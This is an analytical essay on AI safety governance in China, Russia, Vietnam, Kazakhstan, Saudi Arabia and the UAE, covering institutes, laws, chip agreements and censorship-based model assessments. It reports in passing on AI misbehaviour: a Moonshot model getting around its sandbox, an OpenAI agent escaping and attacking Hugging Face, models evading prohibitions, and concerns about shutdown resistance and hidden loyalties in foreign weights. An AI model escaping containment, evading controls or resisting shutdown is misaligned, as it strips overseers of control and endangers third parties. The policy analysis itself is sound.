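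*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how CnAISDA works. CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize); Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Because CnAISDA is a network, the government does not have to choose among rival institutions.

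CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government at home. As of mid-2025 it did not test frontier models itself, although several of its members did. Singer and colleagues suspect the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and found that it had not yet led to domestic safety policies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also points to CnAISDA's limited resources. Still, Singer and colleagues thought Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo might reflect the group's influence. If so, its members have achieved more through their access to the leadership than through the organisation itself.

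Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of the network, has gone further on the technical side. Its researchers follow what they call the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should rise roughly in step with capability, close to the diagonal on a chart of the two. Their framework for frontier risk sets two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning that a developer should add protections and restrict who can use the model. A "red line" marks an intolerable danger, and work on the model or its release should stop there. In a July 2025 report, the researchers applied these thresholds to risks including biological weapons, self-replication and deception. They found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one.

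This is close to what Western safety researchers want, and it includes a rule for stopping. But a laboratory cannot make other companies obey its red lines, and no Chinese law requires them to.

Chinese companies have mostly made promises about safety. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the frontier safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but had not published the results. Outsiders can hardly check whether companies keep such promises.

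Alibaba was more open about its methods in an April 2025 report. The company attacks its own models to find weaknesses and screens users' prompts and the models' answers. But according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, most of this work is meant to satisfy Chinese regulations, and the report doesn't discuss catastrophic risks.

The clearest Chinese case for treating AI safety as national security came from Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai. In February 2025, Lu argued in *People's Tribune*, a journal managed by People's Daily, that the government must include existential risks from AI in its national security agenda. Lu warned against putting AI systems that nobody can explain into nuclear command. Lu also proposed a body to coordinate safety work between government, companies and researchers, with the American institute as a possible model.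 In a talk at Alibaba two months later, Lu ranked existential risk above national and military security.

Lu's argument, which a party journal published, is the same as ControlAI's in Britain. It isn't clear that the argument changed any policy. Later that year, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged that scholars' debates about governing AI seemed to have limited influence on policymakers.

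### Safety against speed, or control against speed?

Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that grew out of the National Security Commission on AI, and argues that the United States and China are having different debates. Americans are weighing safety against speed, debating how fast developers should build more capable models when nobody is sure how to secure them. The main Chinese debate, according to Lee, is about control and speed. The party fears that the spread of AI will weaken its control over information, data and social order, but it also wants people and companies to adopt AI quickly.

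Lee assigns the ministries to sides and admits that the fit is imperfect.

| Priority | Main bodies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ministry of State Security; Cyberspace Administration of China | Counter-espionage and political security; rules on content, registration and labelling |
| Speed | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The "AI+" programme, which aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
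| Frontier risk | Ministry of Science and Technology, with scientists outside government | Ethics reviews of research; tests and proposals |

Local officials gain from building data centres and showing that people use AI, so they strengthen the second group. Lee also finds little in the army's public doctrine to suggest that officers want restraint. The frontier-risk group has far less authority than the other two.

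On this account, a Chinese developer worries most about breaking rules on political content, because that could ruin the business this year, and less about a catastrophe that might never happen. Alibaba's report fits this account well.

Lee's description fits American laboratories better than American politics. The dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk was about who controls a model, and Trump has shown little interest in slowing down for the sake of safety. The boundaries are also unclear in China, where the industry ministry helped write the labelling rules and the Cyberspace Administration supervises the standards body that described loss of control.

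A party determined to stay in control also has its own reason to fear AI that obeys no one, as Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Concerns about control and safety would then lead to some of the same rules, such as required tests of whether an operator can interrupt an agent. Lee would probably ask whose control is meant, as Lee does about Xi's phrase "human control." A model that obeyed the security services perfectly would pass every test of human control and still endanger people those services dislike.

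### Signs of change in late 2026

Much of the best evidence against Lee's ranking appeared after Lee wrote in September. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only about 31 (3.6%). Several Chinese companies did more that autumn.

- **Tencent** published an 81-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks.
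- **DeepSeek** asked outside evaluators to test whether people could lose control of V4 Pro.
- **Moonshot** weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the K3 model that got around its sandbox in August.
- **Zhipu** carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.
- **Alibaba** added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

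According to Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, Tencent limited the cybersecurity data it used in training to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. This may also make the model less useful to customers who want help defending a network. But Tencent (2026) also planned to release the weights, which would let other people train the missing skills back in.

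The companies acted without any public order from the government, so their restraint is a weaker sign of official concern than a binding rule would be. They also want foreign customers, who may ask for safety reports. But officials have begun to respond, announcing plans for legislation to cover AI's whole life cycle. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, which Lee describes as favoring speed, said no single company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone.

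In mid-November *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, warned that AI might improve so rapidly in an "intelligence explosion" that it developed goals at odds with human expectations and threatened human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The People's Daily essay, by contrast, blamed the danger on the people who use AI. But some readers may take the *Qiushi* warning as the journal's own opinion, and the warning does not call for AI development to slow down.

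Chinese companies are trying to build the kind of system that the journal warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and its co-founder Tang Jie has said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation to keep every country safe. Tsinghua CISS sees public discussion of AGI by Tang and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as a sign that Chinese and American views on safety are converging. That may be too hopeful. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), believes that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most people think but expect to copy American laboratories' work on alignment and security. A company with that plan could believe in AGI and still spend very little on making it safe.

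Lee seems right about which institutions have power but less right about which ideas can spread. Scientists' warnings about loss of control have been taken up in company tests and the party's theory journal, but they have not yet led China to give any agency a duty to stop a dangerous model. If the planned legislation includes compulsory tests for loss of control, Lee's account will need revising.

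### Who can make the case

American laboratories are badly placed to persuade China of AI's dangers. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Many Chinese engineers don't trust Anthropic either. In a widely shared blog post that month, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI might put most resources in the hands of a few technology companies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as especially unwilling to see Anthropic control the most advanced AI. Liu admitted dreading AI's effect on engineers' own jobs, but kept working because other companies would build it anyway. Someone with those views might welcome limits on AI, but would suspect that Anthropic was proposing them to protect its lead.

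Western arguments about AI are better received in China than Western companies are. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how Chinese online media covered four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years, including one by Amodei. Chinese writers often summarised the essays credibly and with urgency, but they tended to leave out sensitive subjects such as Communist Party control and rivalry with the United States.

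Chinese scientists with official standing can take the argument further. In January 2026, People's Daily published a discussion of superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In July, according to the news site Guancha, Zeng told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed. Vuori calls this kind of advocacy putting an issue on the agenda, and Zeng has the standing to be heard.

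These advocates can't call on the public to press the government, as ControlAI does in Britain. *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) says the debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". The lack of open argument may also weaken the advocates' ideas. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found several leading scientists' views broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy in the details, as though nobody had challenged them hard.

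China's climate policy suggests how its government can come to share a foreign concern. According to *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026), the government at first resisted binding limits on emissions because they might slow economic growth, and some commentators called climate change a Western plot. Twelve government agencies then spent four years studying the effects on China. Their 2006 report found that worsening droughts and other changes already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its Five-Year Plan. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers will take large-scale AI risks seriously once they see them as a domestic problem.

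The comparison with climate policy has limits. Chinese officials could see droughts in their own provinces, but nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe. Wind and solar power also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gas, and its factories could sell the equipment abroad. Testing AI models for loss of control offers smaller benefits. Still, a Chinese study of how Chinese models fail would probably persuade more officials than another warning from California. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has begun this work by testing five leading open-weight models, and it found early forms of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control.

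### Which dangers fit, and what gets lost

Some dangers fit China's existing security categories so well that advocates hardly need a new argument. China already has a ministry and a law that deal with cyberattacks, and it suspects many foreign actors of carrying them out. Biological weapons fit too, because Covid made officials strongly interested in biosecurity. In March 2025, researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned that AI could help people design toxins or pathogens. They proposed that the government register institutions and staff who work on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

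It is less clear whether China's idea of AI security includes loss of control. AI Safety in China reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape human control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because its researchers thought it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks, a familiar danger with an obvious way to study it, and found most of their safeguards inadequate.

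Confidence in the state may make the danger of a rogue AI seem smaller. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing would probably respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. That might work if officials had noticed the system and it was running on computers in China. But OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had escaped, and anyone abroad can run a copy of an open Chinese model.

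Advocates can make loss of control a more familiar concern by blaming it on a foreign country. In a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan used the OpenAI escape to argue that the danger was real. The commentary explains, much as a Western safety researcher would, that an AI system pursuing a narrow goal with powerful tools can do harm without malice. It then blames the incident on America's market-led approach and neglect of safety. This framing could persuade a party audience to accept the technical argument, but it would also let Chinese companies believe that the problem isn't theirs.

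An institution can also leave out dangers by narrowing safety to what it already measures. In April 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, created a safety benchmark that included questions about whether models sought power or showed hostility to humanity. The results it published a year later covered only hallucination, the tendency to make things up, as Jeffrey Ding noted in the newsletter ChinAI. The academy's 2025 report on AI safety still lists failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks. Hallucination is easier to test and matters to every customer, but a model that stopped inventing facts could still resist being shut down.

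Presenting AI safety as protection for the nation most limits discussion of the state's own AI. Advocates can ask officials to guard against hackers, foreign powers and careless companies, but they would take a much greater risk by asking what happens if a system the party built for itself goes wrong. Lu's warning about nuclear command came close to raising that question, because the system would belong to the armed forces and would be dangerous even if no outsider attacked it.

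## What have Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies done?

Xi could warn about losing control of AI that Chinese companies might soon build. Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies have no comparable companies, and the AI most likely to do them severe harm would come from abroad. Their governments talk about AI and security too, but they worry much more about depending on a foreign supplier than about losing control of AI.

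### Russia's draft of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 Russia published a draft law, written by its Ministry of Digital Development, that covered the whole AI market, from the company that trains a model to the person who types into it. The strictest part concerned "trusted" models. Government information systems, and the most important infrastructure belonging to state bodies and state corporations, could have used only models on an official register. According to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), an analysis by a Moscow law firm, a trusted model had to do three things:

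- meet security requirements set by the FSB, the domestic security service, and by FSTEC, the agency that oversees the protection of state computer systems
- process data only inside Russia
- satisfy the quality standards of the industry that would use it.

Several other duties in the draft would have helped AI safety, whatever the ministry intended. The draft required developers to model the risks of a system's intended use. Operators would have had to test for unlawful uses, record incidents, name someone responsible for safe operation, and immediately suspend any system that threatened life, health, property, the environment or state security. Officials who identified a serious threat could have carried out an unscheduled inspection and ordered the operator to fix the problem. The draft generally exempted AI used for defence and state security, so these duties would not have applied to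 the armed forces.

www1.ru's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reported that Russian officials might restrict or ban those three services because they send users' data abroad. Qwen and DeepSeek, Chinese models that anyone can download, looked safer because a Russian company can run them in Russia. Running Qwen on a server in Moscow keeps the data in the country, but it doesn't make the model any less capable of helping a criminal write malicious software.

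### What survived into the law

The public consultation on Russia's draft AI law closed on 15 April (Digital Watch, *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, 2026). By June the bill had "lost its teeth", according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

Lawyers had a lot to do with the cuts. A presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the law firm Denuo, attributes the cuts to that criticism. Businesses also had reason to object. BGP Litigation, another law firm, had warned that companies built around AI might need to offer a second, human-staffed service to customers who wanted one, and that social networks would need a lot of time and money to detect AI-made posts. These objections concerned property, liability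 and cost. Nobody prominent seems to have opposed the duty to suspend a dangerous system, but nobody visibly defended it either, and law firms' summaries of the final text do not list it.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models for sensitive state systems | Only "trusted" models that met FSB and FSTEC requirements | The government may require "sovereign" or "national" models |
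| Developers' duties | Model risks, document the model, prevent discrimination | Take security measures, set operating rules and keep documentation, if the model is sovereign or national |
| Operators' duties | Test for unlawful use, record incidents, suspend dangerous systems | None listed in the law firms' summaries |
| Liability for harm | Divided among developer, operator, service owner and user | Left to other laws and later rules |
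| Labels on AI-made audio and video | Compulsory | Optional for the user |

The State Duma, the lower house, adopted the reduced bill on 8 July, and Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. A presidential council had rewritten a government bill, which the opposition could not have done. This fits Vuori's point that non-democratic rulers also have audiences, though the council was acting to protect the Civil Code.

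### One billion parameters

The law covers "large foundation models", general-purpose programs with at least one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. This threshold is low. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and often became incoherent within a page. Denuo notes that businesses now use models with three billion or more.

A common rule of thumb shows how far this is from frontier AI:

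**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text**

Training a model with one billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations. President Biden's 2023 order asked developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 17,000 times as many.

A low threshold covers dangerous models as well as harmless ones, so it need not be a mistake, but crossing it has few consequences. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the security duties apply only to developers of sovereign or national models. A Russian company that trained a far more capable model without applying for either status would not have these duties. The legal definition even includes models whose results exceed those of human intellectual work, but the law sets no stricter requirements for them than for a model the size of GPT-2.

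### Sovereign and national models

Both categories require a Russian developer. The state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half the votes in the company, which allows a foreign minority partner. The model must answer requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres on Russian territory. It must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

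The categories differ in how much foreign technology they allow. For a **sovereign** model, a Russian company must control every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A **national** model may contain foreign components, even another company's foundation model, if they come with an open-source licence. The national category exists because Russian developers need open-source components. Yelena Ksenofontova's article about an early draft, *加强技术主权,俄推进“联邦人工智能法”*, written for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that hardly any model on the Russian market had been built without them.

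In return, developers get state support, easier access to government data and a chance at protected customers. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted to "mark" Russian AI to support it and bring it into critically important areas, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). As he describes it, the law is mainly industrial policy with a security justification.

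The government has yet to decide how the values check will work, but *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), by Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, suggests it will be more than a formality. Varfolomeeva traces the idea behind it to the December 2011 protests on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square, which Putin took as proof that Western values could destabilise the regime. Russia's 2014 military doctrine then listed efforts to undermine "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" among military threats. In 2024 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that the Russian chatbot GigaChat and ChatGPT had different understandings of good and evil. On this account, the government is trying to protect the regime from foreign chatbots that could be used to weaken Russians' loyalty.

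Varfolomeeva's history explains the vocabulary well but the law less well. Writing in May, she saw the proposal to restrict foreign AI as the latest expression of the doctrine, but two months later the Duma passed a bill without the ban on cross-border services. The restrictions may return, since www1.ru reported that the drafters had moved the subject to later regulations. But a government that saw ChatGPT purely as a weapon would probably not have postponed them.

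The law also takes effect gradually. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the duties of sovereign and national developers begin on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), if the government then reserves a sector for Russian models, anything already in use there on that date can stay until 1 September 2032, provided its data remains in Russia. A bank or ministry that installs a Chinese model this winter could keep it for more than five years. The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set any penalties.

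### Does the law address severe harm?

The published summaries of the law do not mention biological weapons, AI that copies itself, or proof that people can shut a model down. The law's stated aims include the security of individuals, society and the state, which is broad enough to cover all three. The developer's duties are also broadly worded. Denuo describes three: unspecified measures to keep the model secure, operating rules that include how to update and retire it, and documentation good enough to assess "information security".

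A regulator could build on this, for example by including a test of whether a model resists shutdown in the rules for taking it out of service. The Ministry of Digital Development, which is due to become the main regulator, still has most of the detailed rules to write. The reference to information security suggests that the drafters were thinking of hackers and leaks.

Oddly, the check Russia has chosen does not match the danger it fears from foreign models. A national model built on foreign weights could carry the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues warned about. Asking the model about the family or the war in Ukraine would not reveal that loyalty. The FSB and FSTEC requirements in the March draft might have led to tests that could, though the draft did not specify what those requirements would be.

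### Putin's speech of 26 November

Putin expressed the fear of foreign AI at AI Journey, a conference run by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. He said Russia must not be in a position where someone abroad could "press a button" and everything would stop working. He added that it would be just as dangerous if foreigners covertly used a program in their own interests, and reminded the audience of the foreign partners who had left and put Russian businesses in difficulty. Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) also quotes him as saying that a model trained on someone else's values "imperceptibly" suggests them to millions of people and shapes how they think.

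His remedy was for Russia itself to control the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. The Russian word for safety, *bezopasnost* (безопасность), also means security, as *anquan* does. Here it probably meant something closer to security, because it came between warnings about sabotage and foreign values.

In one passage Putin went further, saying that neural networks were becoming cleverer and more cunning and were trying to get round certain prohibitions, according to Vesti's *Путин заявил о необходимости разграничений задач для ИИ и человека* (2026). He wanted the government to define which steps AI agents may not take without human control. This is a safety argument about a threat that does not depend on a foreign enemy, but he made it briefly, in a discussion of how agents might make and carry out business deals. Xi's demand in July that AI always remain under human control was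 much plainer.

Putin spent more time on misuse. He said that AI incidents were multiplying around the world and that specialists called October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. He asked for effective protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses (Vesti, *Путин: наблюдается рост инцидентов с использованием ИИ*, 2026). The same evening he warned against excessive bans. According to the summary in Открытые системы, *Путин: ИИ-агенты уже формируют «агентную экономику»* (2026), he also called for an updated AI strategy running to 2036 and presented AI as a way round Russia's shortage of workers, which gives the government a strong reason not to slow AI down.

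### Selling sovereignty abroad

Russia, which fears depending on foreign AI, is also trying to export its own. The law makes promoting Russian AI abroad a state aim. In June, Sberbank's Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters that the bank hoped to sell to countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that cannot afford to develop a national AI system. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

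The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad* (2026) is sceptical that Russia can offer other countries independence in AI, because Russia does not have it itself. Russia's imports of graphics processors and other AI chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than in the years before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although that figure misses some shipments through third countries. In May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

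The law also does not settle what a foreign customer would control. A government might receive a copy of the model to run and modify on its own machines, or only access to a service in Russia. In the second case, Moscow would hold the button that Putin fears. The arrangement also affects safety, because a customer who cannot inspect or switch off the model has to rely on Russia to notice problems. A customer with a full copy could switch it off, but could also remove any safeguards.

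### Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Kazakhstan adopted its law on AI on 17 November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one on 10 December. Kazakhstan's was the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, the Russian-led trade bloc (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026, *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*). Both governments mostly adapt AI developed elsewhere. For example, a Kazakh university institute built the language model KazLLM on Meta's Llama.

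Kazakhstan's list of banned AI practices draws heavily on the European Union's AI Act. The law prohibits systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit the vulnerable, or score individuals on their social behaviour. It also bans reading people's emotions without consent and using biometric data to sort them by inferred traits such as political views. Some of these bans have exceptions for cases that other laws allow. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created in September 2025, leads on the law. A companion act added administrative fines.

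The Kazakh law addresses national security through its top risk category, high risk, which covers systems whose failure could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, security, the economy or the life of the population. This is a sensible way to regulate an AI system that runs a power grid, but it works less well for loss of control, where the danger may come from a system that works extremely well. Like Russia's law, the bill before Kazakhstan's lower house in September 2025 defined AI to include results that exceed human intellectual performance, but the adopted law has no specific provisions for AI that reaches that level.

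Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, comes closer to safety researchers' concerns. It forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or distort the mechanisms people use to supervise and control an AI system. In a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system and tell the authorities, who can also order a suspension. Russia's drafters included a similar duty in March but seem to have dropped it. Vietnam's ban on disabling supervision applies only to people, so it would punish an engineer who switched off a monitor but would not require anyone to check whether a model could do so itself.

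The Vietnamese law classes an AI system as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security. It also bans faked content that could seriously endanger national security or social order, a clause that officials in a one-party state can interpret very broadly. The Ministry of Science and Technology has the leading role. The law does not cover AI used only for defence, security or cryptography, much like the first Russian draft.

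It is too early to judge enforcement of either law. Neither has been in force for a full year, and Vietnam gave existing systems at least 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. Both governments also want American AI technology, which gives them a reason to be lenient. In October 2023 the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to many countries, including Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Vietnam signed an agreement with Nvidia in December 2024 to open a research centre in the country, and Kazakhstan announced a deal in November 2025 for up to $2 billion of the company's chips. Tokayev has still not chosen a side, and he was a guest at Putin's speech.

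### Chips and promises in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have far more money than Kazakhstan or Vietnam and want to host AI on a much larger scale. To get the chips, they have had to convince the US government that none would reach China.

G42, the leading AI company in the Emirates, went furthest, removing Chinese equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The investment came with an assurance agreement that the two companies developed with the Emirati and US governments. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to align their national security rules with America's. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met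 strict security and reporting requirements.

G42 gave up business with China to meet these commitments. The commitments restrict who can get access to the chips but don't address what the models running on them might do, so a data centre could meet every commitment and still run an AI agent that nobody can stop. They do reduce some AI risks, because guards, access records and good cybersecurity make it harder to steal a model's weights, and a stolen frontier model could help a terrorist.

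G42 also signed the frontier safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, as did the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi state research centre that makes the Falcon models. G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework of February 2025 sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities, and calls for stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. It leaves autonomous operation for possible later versions. The framework is a voluntary company policy, but it addresses catastrophic misuse more fully than the Russian, Kazakh or Vietnamese laws do.

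No Saudi company was among the original Seoul signatories, and Humain did not yet exist. The Saudi Data and AI Authority had published voluntary ethics principles. In April 2025 another Saudi agency proposed a Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the kingdom under foreign law. Such "data embassies" could attract investors, but in an emergency it might not be clear which government could order a dangerous model shut down.

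Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Russia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan did not sign it. Neither Gulf state belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes when it first met in November 2024.

An independent AI regulator is hard to imagine in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where members of the ruling families chair the companies it would oversee. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president. Humain belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the company and the fund. An official who wanted to halt a training run would be asking the ruling family to stop its own project. In the earlier worked example, an autocrat rejected shutdown tests when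 the owner of the leading AI company belonged to the winning coalition, and here the owner is at the centre of that coalition. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Tahnoon also chairs, has invested in two foreign laboratories, OpenAI and xAI.

On the other hand, Tahnoon would not need a statute to act, because he is both the security adviser and the company's owner. If he came to believe that a model was dangerous, he could presumably have it switched off that day. Outsiders might never learn of it, and nothing would oblige him to do the same with another dangerous model.

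### Position and regime type

The table rates each state only on what it has done about severe harm from AI, so rules on data, content or chip smuggling do not count towards the last column.

| Country | Main threat named | Main rule or commitment | Step of traction on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Foreign shutdown, foreign values, cyberattack | Law 243-FZ | Official words, brief on loss of control |
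| Vietnam | Harm to people, national security and social order | AI law of December 2025 | Written rules on human control and serious incidents |
| Kazakhstan | Manipulation, and failure of important systems | AI law of November 2025 | Written rules on failures, none specific to loss of control |
| United Arab Emirates | Diversion of American chips | Chip agreements and G42's voluntary framework | Official words, plus company promises |
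| Saudi Arabia | Diversion of American chips | Chip agreements and voluntary ethics principles | Official words |

Regime type can't explain these differences, since none of the five governments faces a free election. It also doesn't explain who passes an AI law. A 2026 survey of AI legislation by the research service of Ukraine's parliament covers Vietnam alongside the European Union, South Korea, Japan, Peru and El Salvador.

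A country's distance from the frontier explains more. Xiaomeng Lu suggested that China began to take the safety of its models seriously once they came close to the best American ones. Russia, Kazakhstan and Vietnam do not have models that close, and their laws treat AI as a product to buy, label and keep running. The Emirates have at least trained large models of their own, and an Emirati company wrote thresholds for biological and cyber risks.

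The effect of depending on chips varies with the supplier. G42 cut its Chinese ties at Washington's request, and its safety promises also helped reassure American partners. Russia cannot legally buy American chips, so it would gain nothing from a promise to Washington and has built its law around independence instead. The wish for investment encourages light rules almost everywhere. It may also have led Kazakhstan to write a law that European companies would recognise.

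Five cases are too few to separate these causes, which tend to occur together. The Emirates need American chips, want American investment and are close to Washington, so their record can't show which of the three mattered most. South Korea also depends on American chips, but its AI law places safety duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations. None of the five has imposed such duties. Korea is a democracy, but it also has stronger AI companies than any of the five, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of elections.

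The effect of regime type is clearer in what the rules protect and whom they leave out. Russia will test whether models conform to official values, and the people who own Gulf AI companies are the same people who would have to restrain them. Exemptions for armies and security services are less distinctive of non-democratic states, since the EU's AI Act has one too.

Conditions on export licences may do more for AI safety in the four states that buy American chips than arguments about national survival. Washington already requires G42 and Humain to report on the security of their chips, and it could also ask them to test the models that run on those chips and report dangerous incidents. Trump's opposition to robust regulation makes that unlikely for now. Such conditions would not affect Russia, because Sberbank is looking for chips in China.

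## How can the argument become a tool of political control?

Russia's new law requires a model to conform to "traditional values" to gain official status. China goes further by requiring every chatbot offered to its public to pass a security assessment that covers political content.

A government could adopt the kind of law that safety researchers want. The law would require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, get approval before release, block dangerous requests and record who makes them. Officials would keep the details secret so that terrorists couldn't use them. Each of these measures has a good reason. But if officials then add "harming the nation's image" to the list of dangers, they can also use the whole system against critics of the government without changing the rest of the law.

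### Widening the harm

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, the 2023 rules that followed ChatGPT, banned a broad range of content from the start. Article 4, quoted at length in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, bans content that incites "the overturn of the socialist system", harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. The Measures also forbid discrimination, terrorism, violence and obscenity.

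In February 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, turned these bans into technical requirements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates part of the requirements, which list inciting the subversion of state power, harming the national interest and promoting terrorism among the main security risks in training data and AI-generated content. An engineer who has to keep all of these out of a chatbot will probably use the same filter for each.

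Words such as "image" and "stability" have no clear limit. An accurate report about a failing bank could damage both. In 2026 Chinese authorities closed accounts that had used AI to make false stories about the armed forces, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026). The summary lists damage to military morale among the harms, but a true story about corrupt generals could also damage morale.

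### Approval before release

Under Article 17 of the Measures, providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a generative AI product needs two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the service with its provincial office. An app that only calls a model already on file can register locally instead. Pan and Xu describe filing as government approval, and Baidu had to wait months to get it for Ernie.

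The duty to file depends on a service's audience, not on what the model can do. The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model with exceptional hacking skills and use it internally without filing, while a small public chatbot that writes poems might need approval. A rule designed to prevent severe harm would put the stricter requirement on the hacking model. Models can cause harm before they are released, as the OpenAI agent did when it attacked Hugging Face in July while still in testing.

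The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups and tells the developer, or an outside firm, how to test for them. These are its main pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
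| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last group includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A model that refuses everything political would fail, so the developer has to teach it which subjects to avoid and how to talk acceptably about the others.

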